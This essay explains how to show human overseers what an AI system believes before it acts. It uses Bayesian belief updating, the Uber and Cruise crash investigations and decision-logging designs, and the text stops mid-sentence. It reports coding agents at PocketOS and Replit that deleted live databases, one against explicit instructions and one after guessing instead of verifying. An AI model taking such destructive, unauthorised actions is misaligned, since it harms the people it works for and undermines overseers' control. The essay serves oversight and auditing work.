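# Showing human overseers what an AI system believes before it acts

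## What an AI system believes when it decides, and why its output does not show it

An AI system, whether it scores loan applications, steers a car or runs commands on a company's servers, chooses each action based on what it believes about the situation. Some of these beliefs come from training or from rules that engineers wrote. Others come from inputs such as sensor readings, documents or messages, and the system infers the rest by combining this new information with what it already had. Any of these beliefs can be wrong, and a system with a false belief can do serious harm even when every component works as intended. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a pizza-delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

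Human oversight of such systems means that a person, the reviewer, approves an action, stops it or examines it afterwards. The reviewer usually sees the action and perhaps a short explanation. For the drone, the explanation might be "descending to delivery point", which would give the reviewer no reason to object. Showing the reviewer the map with its wrong label would have revealed the mistake.

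### Belief, prior and world model

A *belief* is a claim about the world that a system treats as true, or as true with some probability, when it acts. The word does not imply consciousness. A thermostat with a broken sensor can believe, in this sense, that the room is cold. The *decision-time representation* is all the information about the world that the system held and could use when it chose, which includes more than its beliefs.

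A *world model* is the part of a system that represents how the world is and how actions change it. Levine writes it as two probability rules, one for the observations each state of the world produces and one for how an action turns one state into the next. In his account, the world model stays fixed while beliefs change, though he notes that real systems can also revise the model. The drone's belief about its own position changes every second, but it uses the same bad map from take-off to landing.

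"Prior belief" has two meanings that are easily confused. In statistics, it is what someone assumes before seeing the evidence. *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, by Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, contrasts it with the posterior belief, which takes the evidence into account. Someone who asks what a system believed prior to acting usually means the posterior, which the system held after seeing the evidence and just before acting. Research on agents makes the distinction less clear. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that act in an environment, uses "prior belief" for whatever the agent carries over from its previous step, so the same number is the result of one step and the starting point of the next. It is clearest to use *prior* for the assumption made before the evidence of the case, and *belief at decision time* for what the system believes just before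 it acts. Overseers need both, as a small example shows.

### One command, two beliefs

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a probability. The version in odds is the easiest to use by hand. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

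The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of q correspond to a probability of q / (1 + q).

Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) gives the example of a medical test that catches 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50. But if 0.5% of the population has the disease, the odds after a positive result are still only about 1 to 4, a probability of about 20%.

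This example and its numbers are invented. An operator tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent finds a large database, believes it is an unused test copy and is about to delete it. Most of the large databases it found on earlier jobs were unused test copies, so it starts with a prior of 0.90 that this one is too. The database's name ends in "test", which is five times as likely for a test copy as for a live database. This raises the odds from 9:1 to 45:1, so the probability is now 45/46, or about 0.978.

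A second agent gets the same instruction and finds the same name, but it has no earlier jobs to go on, so it starts at a probability of 0.50. Its odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of about 0.833. If both agents follow a rule to delete whenever the probability exceeds 0.80, they issue identical delete commands.

The first agent estimates a risk of about 2% that it will destroy live data, and the second estimates about 17%. The command shows neither figure. A reviewer who knows the rule can infer only that the probability was above 0.80. Even that inference requires knowing the agent's goal, because an agent that was certain the database was live, but gave no weight to losing it, would issue the same command. Levine points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal, which has been proved.

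Even if both agents would delete the database, the hidden difference between them matters once new evidence arrives. Suppose that before the command runs, both read a log showing a connection to the database an hour ago, and that such a connection is five times as likely if the database is live. Each agent's odds that the database is not live fall by a factor of five. The first agent's odds drop from 45:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.90, and it still deletes. The second agent's odds drop to even, and it stops. The agent that looked safer deletes despite the warning because most of its confidence came from earlier jobs and hardly any from this server.

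If the database turns out to have been live, the two agents also need different repairs. The people responsible for the first should examine the assumption it started with, and those responsible for the second should ask why 0.80 was enough to justify destroying something.

Orloff and Bloom state that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true. Suppose the server also holds a backup file that was automatically named after the database. The word "test" now appears twice, but it is still one piece of evidence. An agent that counts it twice goes from 0.50 to 25/26, about 0.96, based on a single label. The final figure looks fine, so only someone who can see which items went into it can spot the error.

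### Keeping a belief up to date

The database example has one claim and one decision. Most agents act many times, in a world that changes as they act and that they see only in part. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it stored only its best guess, it would have no record of the other possibility, and so no reason to go and read a sign on the wall. The robot therefore keeps a *belief state*, a probability for every possible state of the world.

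After each action and observation the system computes a new belief state from the old one:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

- s is a state the world may have been in before the action, and s′ a state it may be in now.
- b(s) is the probability that the system gave to s before, and b′(s′) the probability it gives to s′ now.
- a is the action it has just taken, and o the observation that followed.
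- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The sign Σₛ adds up the results over every earlier state s.
- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o if the action has led to s′.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The system works out the right-hand side for every s′ and then divides each result by their total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

T and O together are the world model. The sum on the right is the system's prediction of the state after the action, before it takes the new observation into account. Multiplying by O then corrects the prediction using that observation.

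Kaelbling and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Four cells lie in a row. The third is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that would hit the end of the row stays put. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells, and it moves east. The prediction step gives the four cells probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot does not see the goal, so the third cell's probability drops to zero, and rescaling the others to sum to one gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After another move east, again with no goal in sight, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot has had the same view twice, but its belief that it is in the last cell has risen from one in three to nearly three in four.

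For the database, the formula reduces to the odds form. The database is either a test copy or live, and if it does not switch between these states, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. Dividing the result for one state by the result for the other cancels the total and leaves the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

The prediction step matters when the state can change. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left the step out by mistake, which gives wrong beliefs in such cases. Suppose the first agent stops for the night with its belief at 0.978, and there is a 5% chance that somebody puts a test copy into service by morning. It should start the next day at about 0.93. Levine calls this predicted belief the prior for the new step. This connects the two meanings of "prior belief", since the agent's starting assumption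 each day is its conclusion from the day before, adjusted for what its world model predicts has changed.

The most useful idea for oversight in the 1998 paper may be its separation of the state estimator, which maintains the belief state, from the policy, which turns that belief state into an action. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief state contains all the information the past provides about the present state of the world. If a system has this structure, a reviewer can ask to see its belief state. Many systems do not, and a belief state also requires a list of every state the world might be in. The paper's office robot has such a list, but there is no ready-made one for a company's servers.

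### Where the representation sits

In a scoring model, the representation is a row of named variables. A lender's model might use income, years at the current address and past defaults to estimate the chance of a missed payment. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this kind, the software multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the logarithm of the odds. Orloff and Bloom show that Bayes' rule has a similar form in logarithms, with a term for each piece of evidence added to the log of the prior odds. The match is only approximate, because fitted weights also account for overlaps between the variables. Still, everything the model took into account about the applicant fits on one line, which takes very little storage. But the variable names don't always make clear what the values mean. An income of 0 may mean that the applicant earns nothing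 or that nobody filled in the field, and the model treats the two alike.

An automated vehicle's software turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of tracked objects. Each entry has a label such as "pedestrian" or "car", a position, a speed and often a predicted path. The planning software works from this list, so it does not account for objects missing from it. To estimate position, engineers have long used methods such as the Kalman filter, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe as a running estimate with an ellipsoid of uncertainty around it.

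Empty space on the list is also ambiguous, because the sensors may have covered a spot and found nothing, or may never have covered it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes with an unseen blind spot. If the car's software imagines a few possible futures and the neighbouring lane happens to be free in all of them, the move looks safe. A direct query about the blind spot would show that its state is uncertain, and the sensible action would be to check it first.

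Language-model agents are the hardest of these systems to inspect. At each step, the surrounding software sends the model its *context*, all the text and data it receives for that step, including instructions, retrieved documents, and the results of earlier commands. The model processes the context using its *weights*, numbers fixed by training, and produces text. The software extracts a command from this text and runs it. To produce this text, the model computes *activations*, long lists of numbers that exist only while it processes the input.

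In the database case, the context would contain the operator's instruction and the name ending in "test". What the model learned in training about databases with such names is in its weights. If it judges that this database is disposable, that judgement is in its activations. No variable is labelled "probability that this is a test copy", so nobody can simply look the number up, and researchers have only partial methods for reading activations.

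There may not even be one stable number to find. According to *PABU* (2026), a paper on more compact memories for agents, standard agents act on an ever-growing text prompt that contains their whole history, including irrelevant material. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that a language model may therefore act differently on two histories that justify exactly the same belief but differ in order or wording. An agent acting on a proper belief state would take the same action both times.

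Their remedy is to have a separate program compute the belief state and pass it to the language model in place of the raw history. The operator can read the full set of probabilities at every step. Kumar and colleagues tried a related design, in which the model can query such a program. In one of their test environments, a text game about household chores, the program assigns equal probability to each place an object could be. Once the agent has searched a place, the program sets that probability to zero and rescales the others. Access to these beliefs improved the agents' results, which suggests that the models were not keeping track very well on their own. The evidence is modest because the researchers built the programs by hand and included knowledge of the games' rules, which may account for some of the gain.

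### Four things a reviewer may see

The *output* is the command, score or manoeuvre. It shows what is about to happen and to what, which is enough for some purposes. For example, an overseer does not need to know what the system believes to enforce a rule against deleting any database without a backup. But an overseer cannot tell the agent at 0.978 from the agent at 0.833 by their output.

The *inputs* are what the system received, and they determine what it could have known. If the log with the recent connection never entered the agent's context, careful inference could not have saved the database, and the fix is to change what the software retrieves. A reviewer has to check what reached the model, since software may cut or summarise a long history first. The inputs, initial belief and world model are enough to recompute every later belief for a system with an explicit belief state, but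 not for an ordinary language-model agent. The two database agents got the same instructions and found the same name, but differed in the assumptions they brought to the task.

An overseer most wants to see the *representation* the system forms from its inputs. If an agent reports "Test copy, 0.978", a database administrator can contradict it in a second, before anything is lost. But the figure alone doesn't show how much of the agent's confidence came from its prior and how much from the evidence. An agent can reach 0.978 from a prior of 0.90 and evidence that favours a test copy five to one, or from a prior of 0.50 and evidence that favours it forty-five to one. In the second case, almost all the confidence came from evidence on the server itself. A reviewer can distinguish the two cases if the prior and the evidence are reported separately. Neither the figure nor this breakdown establishes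 that the claim is true, or that the agent acted because of it.

A *justification written afterwards* is the easiest of the four to obtain, since anyone can ask a language model why it did something. On 24 April 2026, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS, along with its backups, in a single call to the company's cloud provider. Gizmodo printed the agent's justification, in which it admitted that it "guessed instead of verifying" and had not read the provider's documentation. The remark about the documentation is useful because it can be checked against a record of the agent's commands. The remark about guessing is much weaker evidence, because the model produced it after the deletion and could have written the same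 words whether it had treated its assumption as nearly certain, treated it as barely likelier than not, or never weighed the matter at all.

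## Two vehicle crashes in which the system's view of the road was recorded

The agent in the PocketOS case explained its beliefs only after it had deleted the database. Automated cars left better evidence in two crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. In each case, the car's software had stored how it classified nearby objects and where it predicted they would go, so investigators could compare these records with what was on the road.

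Both cars ran *modular* software, in which separate parts classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's path. Engineers had to define what each part passed to the next, and they used ordinary categories such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian", so people could read many of the system's beliefs directly from the stored data.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the stored data to work out how the software had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her. The classes and predicted paths below come from the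 NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and the speeds come from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Other" was the software's class for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 44.3 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 44.6 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 44.8 |
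| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | 44.8 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane | 44.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 44.6 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 43.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 40.5 |

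Radar detected the woman first, and all the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. For most of the 5.6 seconds, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane, and either would have kept her out of the car's way.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. This would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. At 1.2 seconds, the software still misclassified her, now as a bicycle, but it predicted that she would be in the car's lane and detected an emergency. It sounded an alert one second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

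### Two assumptions in the design

The woman seems to stop and start in the table because of how the software handled reclassified objects. According to NTSB, the software gave most objects a goal typical of their class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. It then predicted each object's path from that goal and the object's earlier positions, its *tracking history*. But whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the positions from before the change.

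At 4.2 seconds before impact, for instance, the software changed the object's class from "other" to "vehicle" and, without a history, predicted that the object would stay still. By 3.9 seconds, the class had stayed the same long enough to build up a short history, so the software predicted that the object would move in the direction vehicles in that lane usually go. Then the class changed again, and the prediction went back to "stationary".

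The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' example computes each new belief from the previous one, so it could learn something from two identical views. Uber's software, by contrast, discarded part of its previous belief every time it changed a label. By the last two seconds before the crash, it had detected the woman at a series of positions leading across the road towards the car's lane, and plotting them together would have shown where she was going.

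The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as the reason the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal, because it assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The crosswalk rule was an assumption engineers had built in beforehand, and the loss of tracking history kept the software from using the evidence that contradicted it.

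### Why the car's motion was not enough

An investigator with only a video of the car or a log of its speed could not have found either assumption. Between 5.6 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman and its prediction of her path, but the car's speed stayed between 44.3 and 44.8 mph, so from outside it looked the same as a car that had not detected her at all.

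The car began to slow about 1.5 seconds before the impact, just as she entered its lane, but NTSB found that the slowdown was unrelated to her. The software had planned it 3.6 seconds before the impact, for a right turn at the next intersection.

The software had recognised the danger, but the car's failure to brake hard after 1.2 seconds is misleading in the opposite direction because it suggests otherwise. Uber's engineers had included a step called *action suppression*. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a more abrupt change in braking than the design allowed, the software held back its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added this step because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.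 After that second, braking within the limit could no longer prevent the crash. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The stored data thus show two separate faults, one in what the software believed and one in how it acted on those beliefs. According to the NTSB, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, to address the first fault, and to stop suppressing braking in an emergency, to address the second. If engineers had only had a record of the car's motion, they would have had little reason to make the first change, because nothing in the motion indicated reclassification.

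### What the operator could see

The operator could see none of this. While the car was moving, a tablet Uber had mounted on the centre console displayed a navigation screen with the route and the car's position. The operator could use the tablet to tag notable events outside, unusual actions by the driving system, and problems with equipment in the car. Even the tag for unusual actions was useful only after a wrong belief had led to a visible action.

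According to the NTSB, Uber expected operators to intervene when a collision was imminent, not merely when the software had misclassified an object. The operators had no way to know about a misclassification from their navigation screen. The software also did not alert the operator when it began to suppress its braking for one second, although she was the main protection against a crash during that time. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

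A better screen probably would not have saved the pedestrian. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB determined that she would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A sound when the system kept changing its classification of an object ahead might have made her look up sooner, but Uber's concern about false alarms would also apply to that warning.

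People's explanations after the event can also be unreliable. The operator told investigators that she had been interacting with the tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

### Who supplied the data

The investigators relied on Uber for the record of the software's beliefs and did not extract it from the car independently. According to NTSB, Uber provided a summary of the relevant data, including the classes and predicted paths, and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The NTSB team that examined the automation included the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving group and a technical adviser from Volvo.

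NTSB found that recordings from the Volvo's factory-fitted control units agreed with Uber's data on the car's motion, but there was no independent check on the classes and predicted paths. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system could detect pedestrians, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, so it stored nothing about the crash. The evidence about what the software believed therefore comes only from Uber's data, though there is some reason to trust that data because it makes Uber's design look bad.

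Summaries also lose detail. The NTSB writes in the text of its automation report that the software initially classified the woman as "other", but the report's table shows that the radar had classified her as a vehicle 0.4 seconds earlier. The slip doesn't change the explanation of this crash. A similar slip would mislead a reader who had only the summary in a case where the first classification mattered.

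After the crash, the NTSB asked what difference Uber's changes would have made. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version correctly classified the woman from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. The software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

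This test was a replay, so its reliability depends on the recorded data and the software used. Uber supplied both and also reported the result. The new software included changes beyond those Uber described to investigators, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history. It is still useful evidence that the sensors had picked up enough information to recognise a pedestrian in time.

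### San Francisco, October 2023

Five and a half years later, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was in a crash in which its software was wrong about several things at once. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of the taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, but she survived.

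Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator a month later, gives the central mistake as the software's classification of a frontal collision as a lateral one. The type of collision partly determined what the taxi did next, because it was designed to stay where it was after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after others. Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems and stated that the taxi would have stayed still with an update. Like Uber's simulation, this is the company's own finding.

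Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the mistake, and published a redacted version of the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the software first detected the woman 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, and classified and tracked her correctly until the Nissan struck her. Within a second of that impact, it began to lose track of her. The taxi braked a quarter of a second before hitting her because the software had detected something in the space ahead, although it was not tracking the object accurately.

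The software located a collision using the object's last position in its tracking data. The woman was by then so low and so close to the taxi that the lidar sensors feeding this part of the system could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her at the side of the taxi, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

Wrong classifications contributed heavily to the Tempe crash. In this case, the software was mistaken about where the woman was, and how it classified her made no difference to what the taxi did after the collision. Exponent points out that the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when it chose how to respond.

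A second false belief came from the map. When the taxi first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to take it. The map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software concluded that the taxi had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Levine's delivery drone had the same kind of problem. Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor. Cruise's recall filing describes only the collision-detection software, so an engineer who relied on it would not have known to look at the map.

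The third false belief was that nobody was under the taxi. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The taxi finally stopped because of another false belief. According to a law firm's report for Cruise, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was ...* (2024), the taxi could have gone on for as much as 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because its left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and the software diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. Someone who saw only the stop might well have concluded that the taxi had detected her.

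### A person the software lost

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi acted as if it had forgotten the woman. It had tracked her until a car hit her a few feet away, so she was very likely still close by, even if the sensors had lost her. A belief state would have handled this better than a single track. When the lidar stopped detecting her, some of the probability for her location should have moved to places the lidar could not see, including in front of the bumper and under the taxi. Koopman holds that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including whether anyone is underneath it.

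The software's world model was also incomplete before the taxi hit anyone. Nearly five seconds earlier, it had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them. But Exponent found that when the software planned the taxi's path, it considered only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other or where the woman might end up if they did.

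Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman, and that the taxi might not have been able to either. Koopman replies that the taxi would have had time to stop if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Exponent's own calculation supports him. There is less dispute about what followed. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

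Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre had a far more accurate picture than the software did. They connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the collision, and one of them saw the woman flung onto the hood and heard the bumps. By then the taxi was already pulling over, and it was not designed to wait for them. Koopman thinks even a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified.

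### What remains unclear

The public knows less about the San Francisco taxi's beliefs than about the Tempe car's, even though the taxi's recorded data may be richer. Exponent reviewed the taxi's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame at Cruise's offices, using a display tool that Cruise had developed. But in the version of Exponent's report that Cruise released, many pages are blank, including most of the detailed account of what the software did after the collision. The list of inputs to the collision detector is also incomplete. Exponent notes that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

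Koopman adds that the published material does not even show which way the software thought the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. He assumes that the hidden passages do not contradict the visible ones, but recommends reading what was published as the most favourable picture Cruise could present. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the mistakes Exponent names happened, but much less confident that there were no others.

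Cruise's statements show why access to the underlying data matters. According to The Autopian, the company prepared answers for journalists claiming that the taxi "detected the pedestrian at all times". This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding that the software tracked her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her and not at all once she was under the taxi. The claim may be defensible if "detected" only means that some sensor registered her.

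At first, Cruise relied on video to inform regulators. It reports that in meetings the day after the crash it played, or tried to play, a 45-second video from nine camera views, expecting officials to ask questions about what they saw. Connection problems interfered with several of these meetings. Even without those problems, the video could only have shown officials that the taxi dragged the woman, not that its software had registered a side impact.

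### Driving systems trained end to end

Both crashes involved modular systems. An *end-to-end* driving system instead uses one neural network, or several trained together, to turn sensor readings into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Such a network can learn to drive without ever having to label an object as a bicycle.

Cruise's software already contained a component of this type, a prediction module that Exponent's analysis for Cruise describes as an end-to-end learned model. It turned tracked objects and scene information into predicted paths. Koopman notes that the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, before she reached the Nissan's lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. An investigator can read that prediction in the stored data but can't trace it to a written rule, the way NTSB could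 trace each "stationary" prediction in the Tempe crash to a rule in Uber's design.

In a fully end-to-end system, this difficulty extends to everything between the sensors and the commands. Developers can still store the sensor readings and the commands. To get something like the Tempe table, they would have to add another output, for example by training the network to produce a list of objects as well as a path. The Tempe and San Francisco investigations do not show how far the end-to-end systems of 2025 and 2026 do this. Anyone who oversees such a vehicle should ask its developer which intermediate outputs the software produces and how long they are kept.

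An added list would also be weaker evidence than the one from Tempe. Uber's planning software worked from the predicted paths, so a wrong prediction led directly to a wrong plan. A network that produces a list alongside its driving commands may have based the commands on something else, so it could list a pedestrian correctly and still drive as though she were not there. Even Cruise's modular taxi did not depend entirely on its list of tracked objects, since it braked for an occupied space after losing track of the woman in it.

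## Choosing what to record for each decision

Investigators could work out what the cars in Tempe and San Francisco had believed only because engineers had decided beforehand what the software should store. Anyone who runs a scoring system or a language-model agent has to make the same decision, and the software's default logs are rarely enough. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) examined what an investigator could recover from sample logs in six common agent formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Every log contained the action, but none contained the model's reasoning in a usable form, and half lacked the policy the agent was acting under.

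Solozobov also applied the test to the public record of a July 2025 incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The record established what the assistant did and for whom, but not which policy applied or what the assistant had permission to do. The study is a small pilot with one hand-made example per format, so it is weak evidence about any one company's product. The overall pattern is still plausible, because programmers mostly use such logs to find software faults, and to do that they need to know what happened more than what the system believed.

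### What the system received

A decision record should start with the input exactly as the system received it. For a language-model agent, this is the whole context, copied after the surrounding software assembles it and just before the model processes it. Without it, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent that deleted the database had received the log of the recent connection.

For a scoring model, the record needs the values of the variables the model used at the time of the decision. A customer number that points to a database is not enough, because the database will change. Without these values, nobody can say whether the decision was reasonable given the data the system had.

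Many agents search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the context, and some keep notes from earlier jobs, their *memory*. The record should also contain the exact text that the software retrieved from either source, because people edit documents and agents rewrite their notes. Without it, a reviewer may be unable to trace where a prior came from. The first database agent started at 0.90 because of its earlier jobs, and only its memory would show which jobs those were. It also helps to store the search query and the titles of documents that the search found but the software left out, since one of those documents might have corrected the agent.

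Tool results are what an agent gets back from the commands it runs, such as a list of files or a reply from another company's server. They belong in the record because they often can't be reproduced, particularly if the agent has since deleted the files. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent misread a correct result or was given a wrong one. Error messages belong in the record too. A search for recent connections may return an empty list because there were none or because the search timed out. If the agent takes a time-out to mean there were no connections, a fault in the tool has given it a false belief.

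### A customer record corrected after a refusal

In this invented example, a lender's model refuses a customer a loan on 3 March because her record gives her income as 0. She complains, and on 10 March an employee finds that an import program had turned a blank field into a zero. The employee enters her real income of 42,000. In June, a reviewer looking into the refusal finds 42,000 in the database and runs the same model with that figure, and it approves the loan. It looks as if the model malfunctioned in March, so engineers start searching it for a fault, although it worked as designed on the number it received. The import program may still be writing zeros into other customers' records.

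*Point-in-time capture* prevents this mistake by preserving the data as they were when the system decided. The simplest way is to copy the values into the decision record. Another is to keep every old value in the database so that a reviewer can look it up later. This saves space when many decisions use the same data, but it requires two dates for each value: when it became true and when the database received it. The customer had earned 42,000 since January, so a search for her income on 3 March returns 42,000, but a search for what the database contained that day returns 0.

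Even that search can give the wrong answer if the model did not read the database directly. Scoring systems often take their inputs from a *feature store*, a separate collection of variables computed in advance, which may be hours behind the database. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, lists gaps in these stores' history among the things that make a decision harder to recover. Copying the values as they enter the model avoids the problem. For a model with a few dozen variables, this takes a few hundred bytes per decision, so there is little reason to rely on anything else.

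### What turned the inputs into an action

The same inputs can lead to different actions in different versions of a system. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) gives a minimum record for cases where a model's output determines the next step: the model version, the input, the rule or threshold, and the step that followed. The review also lists details that are easy to overlook, such as the random seed, the hardware, and the *tokeniser*, which splits text into the units (*tokens*) that a model processes.

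If a company does not record the model and software versions used for each decision, it cannot identify the other decisions affected when it finds a fault in one version. The name of a hosted model may not be specific enough, because a provider can change which version the name refers to.

Settings include thresholds, permissions, standing instructions, and the *temperature*, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. In Solozobov's example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment later proves fraudulent, an investigator needs a log with both numbers, not just "approved", to judge whether the model scored the payment too low or the threshold was too high for that type of payment.

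Intermediate state is what the system computed between input and output, such as the classes and predicted paths from Tempe. For a language-model agent, it includes the model's activations and any plan or reasoning text it wrote. Intermediate state is the most direct evidence of what the system believed, and without it a reviewer can only infer those beliefs from the rest of the record.

Recording the options a system rejected lets overseers see whether a safer action was available and why the system passed it over. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes software that does this. In the paper's main example, a compliance officer asks for a regulatory report on a dataset. The software lists programs that could produce the report, such as a service hosted in the US, a cheaper cloud model and a program on the company's own servers. It removes those that break a rule, such as one about where the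 data may go, and ranks the rest. It then saves the list, the versions of the rules, the relevant circumstances and the reason for each rejection.

Chernov reports a test in which this record contained the answers to all six audit questions, while a log of which proposed actions were allowed contained the answers to two. Since he chose the questions, the result mainly confirms that the record contains what he designed it to contain. The method also works only because the software draws up the list of options itself. If a language model did not generate the option of making a backup, it has no rejected option to record, and if someone asks afterwards what else it considered, it may make up a list.

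For the output, the record should contain the exact text the model produced, the exact command the software ran, and the command's effect. A filter or a person may have changed the command before it ran, so a reviewer who has only one version can't tell whether the model or something around it caused any harm.

### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) stores an AI agent's history as a graph to show how one decision affected the next, which a list of items does not show. It extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. The standard has three kinds of item: entities, such as a file or message; activities, such as running a program; and agents, the people or software responsible. Labelled links between items record, for instance, that an activity "used" an entity or that an entity "was generated by" an activity.

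PROV-AGENT records each tool run and model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. It records the model's name, provider and settings in a separate item. A programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code and sends model calls through a small wrapper program. The software then saves inputs and outputs automatically while the agent works.

The researchers apply the design to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which can build a part from thousands of layers. For each layer, sensors send measurements to a physics model, which predicts how different choices would affect the coming layers. Another program scores these predictions. An agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o then picks one of the choices based on the scores and its own earlier decisions, so one bad choice can affect every layer after it.

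If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an overseer can follow the links back from that decision to the tool run that produced it, and then to the model call with its exact prompt and response. The tool run also links to the scores, the physics model's predictions and the decision for layer 1. Earlier links lead to the sensor readings and the scientist's original settings. If a sensor reading is wrong, the overseer can follow the links forward from it to find every later decision and result it may have affected.

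Souza and colleagues describe five queries of this kind:

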